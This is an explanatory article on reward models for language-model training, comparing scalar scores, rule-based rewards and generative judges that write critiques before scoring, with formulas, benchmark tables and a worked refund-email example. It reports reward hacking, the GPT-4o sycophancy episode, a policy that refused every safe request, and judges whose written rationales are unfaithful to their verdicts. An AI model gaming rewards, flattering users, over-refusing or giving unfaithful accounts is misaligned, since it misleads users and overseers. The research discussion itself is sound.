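# Generative and reasoning reward models: whether written judgements make rewards inspectable, and at what cost

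## Scoring answers by learned number, written rule or written judgement

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training so that high-scoring answers become more common. Most reward models return a single number without explanation. Generative reward models, a newer kind, first write a critique or a chain of reasoning, then give a score or choose between two answers. Developers turned to them partly to get better scores, and many also hoped the writing would let people see why an answer earned its reward. The second hope is harder to test, because a model can write a good explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached the score.

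### How a reward steers a policy

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next word of internet text, so a model that has only been pretrained continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model prompted with a half-sentence about the US president in 2006. The model completed it with George W. Bush, then continued with governors, senators and stray calendar entries.

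Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. Most later work uses variations of the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and a separate model, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings.

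The last step is a loop. The policy, meaning the language model in training, writes an answer to a prompt. The reward model returns a number for it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights. Lambert boils the adjustment down to a product of two terms, which for a whole answer looks like this:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})$$

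The gradient is the direction in weight space that makes this answer more likely. $\Psi$ measures how good the answer was, usually compared with the policy's average answer. A positive $\Psi$ makes the policy more likely to write similar answers, and a negative $\Psi$ makes it less likely. $\Psi$ is the only information the algorithm gets about quality. When an answer scores well because of its clear opening sentence, the update also makes its rambling ending more likely, and it takes the scores of many other answers to separate the effects of the two.

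Reward hacking occurs when the policy finds answers that score well but aren't what the designers wanted. Lambert regards it as unavoidable wherever the reward is a learned model, because the model only approximates what people want and training optimizes hard for high scores. He describes an experiment in which researchers split a set of human preferences in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against only one of them. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. The usual defence, which the InstructGPT team used, is to penalize the policy for drifting too far from its starting point. This limits the damage but slows training.

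This failure reached the public in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so eager to agree that it replied with admiration to a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". Lambert points out that preference data can encourage such agreement if it gives supportive answers too much weight relative to accurate ones.

### A learned number

For example, a user might ask for an email of under 80 words that requests a refund and includes the order number. Answer A includes the number but is 110 words long, while answer B is 70 words long but omits the number. Each answer breaks one requirement, and which is worse is a matter of judgement.

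A scalar reward model, the kind that returns only a number, might give A 1.3 and B 0.9. The numbers have no natural unit. They get their meaning from a formula that turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here the gap is 0.4, and $\sigma(0.4)$ is about 0.60. The model's prediction is that about six people in ten would pick A.

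Statisticians have used this form, the Bradley-Terry model, since 1952. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used it to learn rewards from people's comparisons of short clips of an agent's behaviour. The paper likened the reward gap to the gap in Elo points between two chess players. It also adjusted the formula to allow for people making mistakes at some constant rate, however large the gap is.

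Training uses the same formula to fit the scores to labelers' choices. The loss for one comparison is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. In the refund case, the loss is 0.51 if the labeler picked A. If the labeler picked B, it is 0.91, and training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. Only the gap enters the formula, so scores of 11.3 and 10.9 would be equivalent to the scores in the refund case. Because the overall level of the scores is arbitrary, the InstructGPT team shifted them all so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

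The 0.60 is therefore a prediction about particular people, and InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. In a cross-validation test, reward models matched the preferences of the labelers who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of labelers left out of the training 69.6% of the time. These rates are decent given how often the labelers themselves agreed, but a policy could still find many answers that the model scores wrongly.

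A reader can check little about 1.3 and 0.9 except whether they rank the answers as the reader would. Someone with access to the model can also experiment, for example by cutting A to 75 words and scoring it again to see whether the number rises. This works, but it requires guessing what to change. The 1.3 alone doesn't show whether it came from the order number, the extra 30 words or a polite greeting.

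Such a fault can go unnoticed until a policy has been trained, as happened at OpenAI. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model trained partly on human rankings of answers to sensitive requests. A policy trained against it got a "perfect" score on safety but refused every safe request in the test set. Only a third of the comparisons for safe requests included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers. The safety data made up about 1% of the reward model's training set, and the team noticed the problem only after the reinforcement learning run.

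### Written rules, and the model that grades them

Mu and colleagues instead wrote down the behaviour they wanted. OpenAI has used this method in its safety training since the launch of GPT-4, according to *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. The method is halfway between a bare number and a written judgement.

The team started from propositions, which are statements about an answer that are either true or false: it contains a short apology, it criticizes the user's morals, it complies with at least part of the request. Rules then order the combinations. For a request that the model should refuse outright, the best answer apologizes briefly, states that it cannot help and does not lecture; the worst contains the forbidden material. To find out which propositions hold, the researchers gave another language model, the grader, a prompt with a few examples and an instruction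 to output only "yes" or "no". The probability that the grader puts on "yes" becomes a feature $\phi_i$. The reward for prompt $p$ and answer $c$ is a scalar reward model's score plus a weighted sum of features:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i} w_i\, \phi_i(p,c)$$

The scalar model $R_{\text{rm}}$ in this sum was trained only for helpfulness, on data without unsafe requests. To fit the weights $w_i$, the team generated four answers of different, known quality for each of about 6,700 prompts. They chose the weights to minimize a hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better}))$, which is zero when the better answer scores at least one point higher. With around twenty features per type of request, the fit took a couple of minutes on a laptop.

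In the refund case, suppose a person writes two rules and sets their weights by hand, giving 2 points for including the order number and 1 point for staying under 80 words. Answer A gets 2 points and answer B gets 1. On the scalar scores alone, A leads by 0.4, which is 0.6 short of the one-point margin, so the hinge loss is 0.6. With the rule points added, A has 3.3 and B has 1.9. A's lead of 1.4 exceeds the margin, so the loss is zero.

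This list is much easier to inspect than the scores 1.3 and 0.9. A reader can look for the order number, count the words, and object that 2 to 1 is the wrong ratio for a user who set a hard word limit. They can also see what the list leaves out. An insulting 70-word email with the order number would score the maximum of 3. An email with an invented number might too, if the policy learns that any plausible string of digits earns the points.

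The weak spot is the grader. OpenAI describes it as "a fixed language model", and fixed here means that it does not change while the policy trains. It remains a learned model, and it makes mistakes. Mu and colleagues measured how often graders of four sizes judged propositions correctly:

| Grader size | Mean accuracy on propositions |
|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% |
| Small | 68.1% |
| Medium | 74.8% |
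| Large (comparable in size to GPT-4) | 93.6% |

The smallest grader did worse than chance on yes-or-no questions, and even the largest judged "provides a complete and accurate response" correctly only 83% of the time. These accuracies may be slightly overstated, since the 518 hand-labelled answers used to measure them were also used to tune the grading prompts. The errors also affected the policy, which refused more safe requests when the graders were smaller. So anyone can read the rules, but the grader applies them by giving a probability without reasons, much like a scalar score.

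Some rules avoid this entirely because a short program can check them, for example by counting words. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same approach in mathematics and coding, where checkers compare a result with the known solution or run tests on the code. The approach works only where somebody can state the right answer in advance, so judging whether the refund email is polite takes a person or a learned model.

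The mixture did well as a training signal. Researchers on the team, who did not know which model had written each answer, judged 97.3% of the rule-trained policy's answers free of forbidden content and found that it avoided needless refusals 97.0% of the time. The policy trained on human safety rankings scored 100% and 84.7% on the same measures. The F1 scores combining the two measures were 97.1 for the rule-trained policy and 91.7 for the other. A baseline trained without safety data reached 95.8, so the rule-trained policy's gain over it was small, about two standard errors. OpenAI warns that moving safety checks from people to models can reduce human oversight and amplify biases in the grader.

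Later work still uses explicit criteria and weights. In the tests of *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method for safety training of reasoning models, a language-model grader agreed more closely with human scores when its prompt included written scoring guidelines. Giving one part of the method's reward four times the weight of the others made training unstable and lowered the final results. Mu and colleagues had seen a similar problem on a smaller scale, where hand-set weights generally produced more needless refusals than fitted ones. Even someone who can read every weight may therefore be unable to predict how the policy will behave.

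### A written judgement

A judge is a language model that evaluates answers by generating text. Lambert reprints a widely used prompt that instructs the model to compare two answers to a user's question, explain itself briefly, ignore the order and length of the answers, and finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie in a fixed format. A program can extract the verdict and convert it into a reward number. A judge used this way in training is a generative reward model.

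For the refund emails, a judge might write, "Answer A includes the order number, which the shop needs to find the purchase. Answer B is brief, but without the number the customer will have to write again." The judge would then choose A.

The written judgement gives more information than the scalar model did, and in one respect more than the rules did, because the judge explains why the number matters. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, rates critiques as more expressive and more interpretable than scalar rewards. A reader can compare each sentence of the judgement with the emails. They can also notice that it never mentions that A breaks the 80-word limit by 30 words, and may reasonably distrust the verdict for that. An omission is much harder to notice when the only output is a score of 1.3.

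*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls scalar reward models opaque, but also finds that the reasoning of existing generative judges is often superficial and does little to help them reach a reliable verdict. It trains the judge to reason at length, using reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 when the verdict matches the human label and −1 when it does not. Because this reward depends only on the verdict, a judge that reasons nonsensically receives the same reward as one that reaches the same verdict through careful comparison.

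### Readable, faithful, sound

A rationale, the reasons a judge states for its verdict, can have three properties. It is *readable* if a person can follow it, *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the verdict, and *sound* if its reasons are right. A rationale can have any of these without the others, as the refund emails show.

Suppose the judge is biased towards long answers. It chooses A because A is longer, then writes the two sentences above about the order number. Those sentences are readable and give sound reasons, but they are not faithful. The bias does damage later, when a padded answer beats a concise one on another prompt and the policy learns to pad.

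Now suppose the judge miscounts. It writes that A has 75 words and includes the number, so A meets both requirements, and the miscount leads it to choose A. The rationale is readable and faithful but unsound, even though many people would also have chosen A.

A judge might also work through the comparison in several thousand words of shorthand, abandoned counts and restarts, and get everything right. Its text could be both faithful and sound but would be hard to read, especially at the rate a training run produces judgements.

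Readability, soundness and faithfulness also need different tests. A reader can assess readability by reading the judgement, and soundness by checking its claims against the emails. Testing faithfulness requires an experiment, because a judge swayed by length could write the same text as one that relied on the order number. A researcher could, for instance, shorten A and see whether the verdict changes.

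The rule-based score is surprisingly faithful to its own entries, because its points are just those entries multiplied by their weights. But the grader doesn't explain why it answered "yes". The rule-based score is also only part of the reward that Mu and colleagues trained on. For answer A, 1.3 of the 3.3 points come from the scalar model.

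## How a written judgement becomes a reward number

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs one number per answer, but a judge writes sentences. The method of converting those sentences into a number determines how much of the reward a person can trace back to the judge's text. Five methods are common, and they differ greatly in how much text they leave for a person to read.

| Method | Reward | What a person can read | What stays numerical |
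|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict word alone | Probability of "Yes" | Nothing | The whole score |
| Rationale, then verdict word | The same probability, averaged over several rationales | Each rationale and its verdict | The probabilities and their mean |
| Score written in the text | The number a program finds there | The rationale and the score | Nothing, until someone averages several scores |
| Critique, then scalar head | The head's output | The critique | The whole score |
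| Pairwise verdict | Odds of beating another answer | The comparison and the winner | The odds and the conversion |

Three research groups developed most of these methods in papers from August to October 2024.

### The probability of a verdict word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token it assigns a probability to everything it could write next. A judge that has read a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" has therefore already produced a score:

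$$r(x,y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y)$$

Mu and colleagues' graders, which checked propositions about safety answers, worked this way. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) used the same idea to train verifiers, models that judge whether a solution is correct. The fine-tuning raises the probability of "Yes" after correct solutions and of "No" after incorrect ones.

The main baseline was a scalar reward model trained on labelled solutions, which computes its score from a special token and maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The verdict-word version did about as well or slightly better. It is just as opaque as the scalar model, so a reward model called "generative" may not write any text. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes scoring by the probability of a generated label as a classic form of generative reward model.

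The format still suits training because a probability shows how confident the judge is, unlike a bare yes or no. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trains a verifier without written rationales and uses the verifier's confidence as the reward in reinforcement learning.

### Averaging over sampled rationales

A judge can also write a rationale $v$ before its verdict, so that the probability of "Yes" depends on the rationale as well as the answer. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so a second attempt gives a different rationale and often a different probability. Zhang and colleagues sample $K$ rationales and take the mean:

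$$r_K(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i), \qquad v_i \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x,y)$$

They use $K = 32$ by default and call this majority voting, although the formula averages probabilities and never counts votes.

Suppose a judge writes three rationales for refund email A, with "good" as the verdict word:

| What the rationale mentions | Probability of "good" |
|---|---|
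| The order number, which lets the shop find the purchase | 0.9 |
| The polite tone and the clear request | 0.8 |
| The length, 110 words against a limit of 80 | 0.2 |

The mean of the three scores is 0.63. Counting verdicts instead would give two out of three, or 0.67. The rationale about length pulls the reward down from 0.85, so the policy is partly penalized for breaking the limit. But 0.63 alone doesn't show this, because three rationales with middling scores would give the same mean. Someone who read one of the three rationales at random would miss the length problem two times in three.

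Zhang and colleagues argue for averaging because single rationales contain reasoning errors, which the mean dilutes. This works when different samples make different errors. Here the dissenting rationale is most likely right, since the user set a hard limit and the other two rationales both overlook it. Taking more samples would give a steadier estimate of how often the judge overlooks the limit, but it wouldn't correct the error.

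The rationales only partly explain even the individual probabilities. The third one explains why A's score should be low, but not why it is 0.2 rather than 0.05.

### Generative Verifiers

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested their verifiers with Best-of-$N$ selection. A fixed model writes $N$ solutions to a problem, the verifier scores each one, and the top-scoring solution counts as the answer.

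Their main training data came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 problems, and the team sampled at most 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions per problem. Gemini also wrote the rationales, and the team kept those that reached the right verdict. Because a yes-or-no guess is right half the time, this filter alone would have kept many poor rationales, so the team first showed Gemini a reference solution with the correct answer. Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters learned to write similar rationales without seeing the reference.

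Picking the best solution this way raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. That comparison is with no verifier at all, so it overstates what the writing adds. A fairer test used exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, which are mostly harder than the school problems the verifiers had trained on:

| MMLU subject | One solution, no verifier | Scalar verifier | Verifier with rationales |
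|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the gain came from having any trained verifier. The rationales added between 0.5 and 3.5 points, with larger gains in harder subjects. They mattered more on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the verifier with rationales needed only five solutions per problem to match the scalar verifier with 32. It also beat Gemini 1.0 Pro prompted as a judge, although Gemini is the more capable model and wrote the training rationales.

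Conditions were best on two string puzzles, sorting words and joining their last letters, because a program could write flawless rationales for training. On these puzzles, the verifier picked solutions nearly as well as a perfect verifier would. On school mathematics the rationales contained errors, and training on several per solution helped, perhaps because the errors partly cancel out.

Zhang and colleagues print rationales beside the scores, so readers can compare them. One problem asks for the equation of a line, and the solution contains an algebra mistake. The scalar verifier gave it 0.827. The printed rationale reworks the faulty step correctly and ends with "No". Anyone who read only that rationale would expect a score near zero, but the score averaged over all samples is 0.438, so other samples must have put a good deal of probability on "Yes".

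The text can also mislead by citing an "Expected Answer", as many of the rationales do, because the verifier has no answer key at test time. It learned the phrase from rationales that Gemini wrote with access to a reference solution, and it now generates the expected answer itself. In one example, a shop gives a free scoop of ice cream for every two bought. The verifier calculates that the customer gets six scoops, then gives the expected answer as 4. It still correctly rejects the proposed answer of 3. A reader can see the contradiction in the rationale, but not in the averaged score of 0.0487.

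With 16 solutions per problem and 32 rationales per solution, the 1,300 test problems require roughly 670,000 rationales, and few people would read them all.

### A score written in the text

A reward is easiest to trace when the judge writes the number itself. Wu gives the example "The score of this response is 3 out of 5", from which a program can extract the 3 and use it as the reward, with no hidden step in between.

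The price is a coarse scale. A judge that gives both refund emails 3 out of 5 leaves the policy no reason to prefer either, whereas the scalar model separated them by 0.4. Averaging several samples breaks some ties: scores of 3, 3 and 2 give 2.67. Another option is to weight each possible score by the probability the judge puts on it:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \cdot p_\theta(s \mid x,y,v)$$

If the reward is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, a judge that puts 0.6 on "3" and 0.4 on "2" gives a reward of 2.6, even though its written score is 3. A training run also needs a rule for judgements the program can't parse, such as "a solid 3, perhaps a 4". If that rule assigns zero, the policy loses reward because of the judge's formatting.

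### Critique-out-Loud

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, kept the scalar reward model and gave it something to read. An ordinary language model ends in a layer that turns its internal state into token probabilities. A scalar reward model replaces that layer with a small "head" that outputs one number. The Critique-out-Loud model has both. It writes a critique $c$ of the answer, and the head then scores the prompt, the answer and the critique together:

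$$c \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y), \qquad r = r_\theta(x, y, c)$$

Training starts from pairs of answers with a known winner, $y^+$, and loser, $y^-$. The model first learns to imitate critiques by a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B. It then writes its own critiques of all the training answers, and these replace the borrowed ones. In the last stage it trains on the Bradley-Terry loss from the first section, now with critiques included, plus a term that stops it forgetting how to write them:

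$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+,c^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-,c^-)\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}}$$

The team compared the result with a classic scalar model on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Critiques raised average accuracy by 4.65 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 points for one with 70 billion. The benefit was smaller when the models chose the best of 16 answers to open-ended questions. Critiques raised the chosen answers' win rate against a fixed opponent by 1.84 points for the smaller model and 0.89 points for the larger.

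Those win rates call for some caution because Llama 3.1 405B labelled which training answers were better, wrote the first critiques and judged the final comparison. A reward model that had learned its preferences would do well whether or not people share them. RewardBench is a more independent check because its labels come from elsewhere.

One experiment skipped the middle stage and trained the head on the large model's critiques. Although these were presumably better, average accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the smaller reward model and 3.03 for the larger. That left the smaller model about a point below one that writes no critiques. Ankner and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between the critiques used in training and those the head receives in use. A head trained this way seems to respond to quirks of a particular model's writing as well as to what the critiques claim.

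This limits what the critique can explain. In one illustration, the critique describes the answer's suggestions as correct but faults an omission, and the reward is 0.379. A reader could not derive that number from the critique. The head also takes the answer itself as input, so it could give refund email A a high score after a critique that faults its length.

Another option is to sample several critiques and average their rewards. This raised RewardBench accuracy on reasoning problems by at most 0.70 points and had no consistent effect elsewhere. The gain came from answers of one or two sentences; for longer answers, accuracy fell once the number of critiques passed eight.

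### GenRM

Both systems so far score one answer at a time. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) built a judge, based on Llama 3.1 8B, that compares two. It reads a prompt and both answers, writes an explanation and ends with A or B. They call it GenRM, an abbreviation that Zhang and colleagues also used for their verifiers.

The researchers needed only preference labels to train the judge, with no example rationales. They borrowed from the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a 2022 method in which a model learns from its own successful reasoning. The judge writes a comparison of the two answers, a filter keeps the text if the verdict matches the label, and the judge trains on the comparisons that remain. This version is called STaR-SFT, where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.

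A second version, STaR-DPO, also uses the failures. It pairs a rationale that led to the right verdict with one that led to the wrong verdict, and trains the judge to favour the first. If $v_w, I_w$ are the rationale and verdict of the successful attempt and $v_l, I_l$ those of the failed one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v_w, I_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v_w, I_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v_l, I_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v_l, I_l)}\right)$$

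Each fraction measures how much more likely the judge is to write that text than a reference copy of itself, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, applied to texts the judge wrote. Training ran for three rounds, each on a different third of the data.

In a third version, the judge learned from explanations that a model wrote after it was given the label and told to justify why that answer was better. The table compares all the versions after training on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 general preference pairs. The second column shows results on RewardBench, which is an out-of-distribution test because none of the models trained on it.

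| Judge | UltraFeedback (held out) | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, verdict only | 52.3% | 60.6% |
| Untrained, writes reasons | 67.8% | 75.2% |
| Trained, verdict only | 73–74% | 78.9% |
| STaR-SFT | 67.4% | 77.1% |
| STaR-DPO | 73.6% | 82.6% |
| Trained on backwards explanations | 73.2% | 69.5% |

Small differences between these figures mean little. The paper reports 75.2% on RewardBench for the untrained judge in one passage and 77.8% in another, and its headline 81.9% for STaR-DPO matches the second round of training, not the third.

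Filtering by label alone barely changed the judge's performance, while learning from contrasts between good and bad verdicts brought it level with scalar models on familiar data and ahead on unfamiliar data. Training on the backwards explanations worked just as well on familiar data but much worse elsewhere, and the judge's RewardBench score fell with each round. Mahan and colleagues suspect that these texts were too unlike what the judge would write unprompted, so it could imitate them on familiar prompts but produced something else on new ones. A judge trained entirely on GPT-4 rationales had similar trouble, reaching 70.5% on RewardBench. Together with Ankner and colleagues' result, this suggests that such judges learn best from text close to their own.

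Much of STaR-DPO's advantage over the verdict-only judge comes from voting. With a single sampled judgement, STaR-DPO scored 79.2% on RewardBench, compared with 78.9% for the verdict-only judge. Taking the majority vote of 32 judgements added another 3.4 points.

The contrast was sharpest after training on UltraInteract, a set of mathematics, coding and logic problems. Scalar models scored about 94% on held-out problems of the same kind, against 90.2% for STaR-DPO. On RewardBench's reasoning problems, the classic scalar model did worse than guessing, while STaR-DPO scored 87.2%. The untrained judge scored 76.6% on those problems, so STaR-DPO's training had carried over to them. On the rest of RewardBench, STaR-DPO scored 75.0%, slightly below the untrained judge's 78.0%.

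In one of the printed judgements, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark", and answer B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge prefers B as more detailed. The trained judge calls A thin but picks it, because the user asked for two species and B names three. A reader can check that reason against the prompt in seconds, but the label filter never checked it.

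### From a comparison to a reward for one answer

A pairwise verdict isn't yet a reward for a single answer. Mahan and colleagues derive one by running the Bradley-Terry formula backwards. If $p$ is the probability that answer $y$ beats a fixed reference answer $y_{\text{ref}}$, then

$$r(y) - r(y_{\text{ref}}) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With refund email B as the reference and $p = 0.60$ for A, A's reward is $\log 1.5 \approx 0.4$, the gap between the two scalar scores in the first section. The probability can come from the verdict token or from counting votes. With vote counting, A's reward is 3.4 if it wins 31 of 32 votes and infinite if it wins all 32, so someone has to choose a cap.

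The choice of reference matters too, unlike with Bradley-Terry scores, where only the gaps count. A judge that compares freely may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so that A scores above C when B is the reference but below C when C is the reference. Even if all three written comparisons are reasonable, the ranking the policy learns depends on which answer is used as the reference, and that choice isn't stated in any of them.

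Another approach drops the reference and compares every answer with every other. An answer's reward is then its average chance of winning:

$$r(y_i) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} p(y_i \succ y_j)$$

Comparing every pair among eight answers to one prompt takes 28 comparisons. To see why one answer got 0.57, a reader has to read the seven that include it. Some judges also grade the strength of the preference. *Think-RM* (2025) describes both a plain choice between two answers and a scale from −3 to 3, where the sign gives the winner and the size gives the strength of the preference.

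When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect the verdict. Suppose a judge would give answer A log-odds of 0.4 over answer B, but adds 0.6 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. With A first, the judge gives A a 73% chance of being better ($\sigma(0.4 + 0.6)$). With B first, A's chance is 45% ($\sigma(0.4 - 0.6)$), and the verdict flips. Averaging the log-odds of 1.0 and −0.2 gives 0.4, which removes the bias exactly if it is the same for every pair. Judging both orders doubles the number of comparisons, to 56 for eight answers. Averaging also doesn't reconcile the written judgements, so a reader has one rationale for A and another for B, and neither mentions the order.

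Mahan and colleagues relied on a prompt instruction to "avoid any position biases", and didn't report how often swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict. A judge that scores one answer at a time, like Zhang and colleagues' verifier, avoids this bias.

The prompt that Lambert reprints lets a judge declare a tie, but Mahan and colleagues removed that option from theirs, and the scale in *Think-RM* has no zero. The rewards can still record a tie, because a probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of zero and so equal rewards. But the judge has to argue for a winner in the text even when its choice is nearly random. On such pairs the probability reflects the judge's uncertainty better than the text does, and a reader who sees only the text can't tell which pairs these are.

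### What has replaced the 2024 results

The three teams measured how often their judges picked the better answer, or how good the chosen answers were when a judge selected from several. None of them trained a policy against its judge. Zhang and colleagues left that training to future work, as Mahan and colleagues did with the question of whether a policy could learn to exploit such a judge.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) feeds the judge's pairwise verdicts to online DPO without converting them to a number. Online DPO adjusts the policy directly from the winner and loser of each new pair of answers. The paper also names several successors to the 2024 systems, including J1, which is trained partly for consistency when the answers swap positions, and DeepSeek-GRM, which writes its own principles before it critiques. Many of these judges learn through reinforcement learning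 instead of from filtered examples.

RewardBench also now has a successor, RewardBench 2, and Zang and colleagues argue that accuracy on any clean test set misses failures that appear when prompts contain typos or answers arrive in a different format. The 2024 percentages are therefore a poor guide to how well judges perform today. The comparisons within each paper remain more useful, because they hold the base model fixed and change only whether and how it writes before scoring.

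## How judges are trained to reason before they score

Judges in 2024 usually wrote a few hundred tokens before giving a verdict. In 2025 several groups trained judges to write much more, often over a thousand tokens, using a method from mathematics and coding. That method, which developers had used to teach models such as DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length, rewards correct final answers. It also works for judges, because a preference label shows which answer the judge should have picked.

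Training can teach a judge to copy rationales from another source, teach it to favour one of its own rationales over another, or reward it for each correct verdict regardless of what it writes beforehand. Most systems combine two of these methods. The choice matters to anyone reading the judgements because each method controls a different part of the text.

### Copying rationales

The simplest method collects rationales that end in the right verdict and trains the judge to reproduce them. If $j$ is the rationale followed by the verdict, and $j_t$ is its $t$-th token, the loss for one comparison of answers $y_a$ and $y_b$ is

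$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(j_t \mid x, y_a, y_b, j_{<t})$$

The imitation loss weights all tokens equally. With a 400-token rationale and a one-token verdict, more than 99% of its terms concern the wording of the rationale. Imitation therefore closely controls style, structure and vocabulary, but it doesn't check whether the reasons are correct, so the judge learns the teacher's mistakes along with its strengths.

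The quality of the explanations used to train a judge depends heavily on whether the teacher model knew the verdict in advance. For RM-R1, Chen and colleagues gave a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a pair of answers and asked it to justify the one the label favoured. A teacher told to defend refund email A is likely to praise the order number and leave out the 110 words. Mahan and colleagues' backwards explanations had the same weakness, and their judge did badly on unfamiliar prompts.

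In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) began training their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, on a mixture of judgements, some written with the correct answer in the prompt and some without. Those written with the answer sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning problems. Leaving out all the judgements written with the answer lowered the judge's average benchmark score by 0.8 points, and leaving out those written without it lowered the score by 1.4.

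People can also write the rationales. *Think-RM* trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on human justifications from a preference dataset, HelpSteer2, and another on rationales written by a reasoning model, QwQ-32B. On held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, the first copy picked the preferred answer 81.0% of the time and the second 76.1%. On HelpSteer3, a newer and harder dataset, both scored 72.0%. The first copy's judgements were also quicker to read, at about 100 tokens each compared with about 380 for the second. However, human rationales are very expensive to collect.

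### Preferring one rationale to another

A judge can instead learn from pairs of its own rationales, one with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict, as in Mahan and colleagues' STaR-DPO.

The loss controls only the contrast between the two texts, and the label determines which one is treated as better. Suppose the labeler preferred refund email A, and the judge writes two rationales. In one, the judge miscounts A at 75 words, concludes that it meets both requirements and picks A. In the other, it correctly counts 110 words, concludes that breaking a hard limit is the worse fault and picks B. Training on this pair makes the miscount more likely and the correct count less likely.

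Across many pairs, careful counting should lead to the right verdict more often than careless counting, and the method needs only this average advantage to work. Training doesn't correct a habit that never affects the verdict, such as inventing a plausible detail about an answer that loses anyway.

### Paying only for the verdict

Reinforcement learning removes the example texts altogether. The judge writes a judgement $j$ and earns a reward when its verdict matches the label:

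$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(j)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad R(j) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the verdict matches the label} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is outcome-only training. The five systems described below all use it, with small variations, and all use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several judgements of the same comparison and measures each against the group:

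$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\text{standard deviation of the } R_i}$$

$A_i$ then replaces $\Psi$ in the first section's update rule. If six of eight judgements pick the right answer, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.93, so $A_i$ is 0.54 for each correct judgement and −1.62 for each wrong one. One of the six may be based on A's word count and another on its greeting, but training makes both more likely by the same amount. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the comparison adds nothing to the update.

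Only the second term of the objective constrains the wording. It penalizes the judge for drifting from a reference model, usually the judge itself before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues strengthened this penalty to keep their judge's output in the right format. Chen and colleagues tried a separate reward for good formatting, but it made no significant difference because their judge had already learned the format by imitation. The readable structure of such judgements therefore comes from the prompt and the starting model. Reinforcement learning preserves it only as far as the penalty enforces it or it improves the verdict.

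### RM-R1: a rubric or a solution before the verdict

RM-R1 uses the most elaborate reasoning format. Its prompt instructs the judge to sort each request into one of two types. For mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, the judge solves the problem itself and then compares both answers with its solution. For chat, which would include the refund email, it writes a weighted rubric, explains why it chose those criteria, and evaluates both answers, quoting from each. In both cases, the judge ends by choosing A or B.

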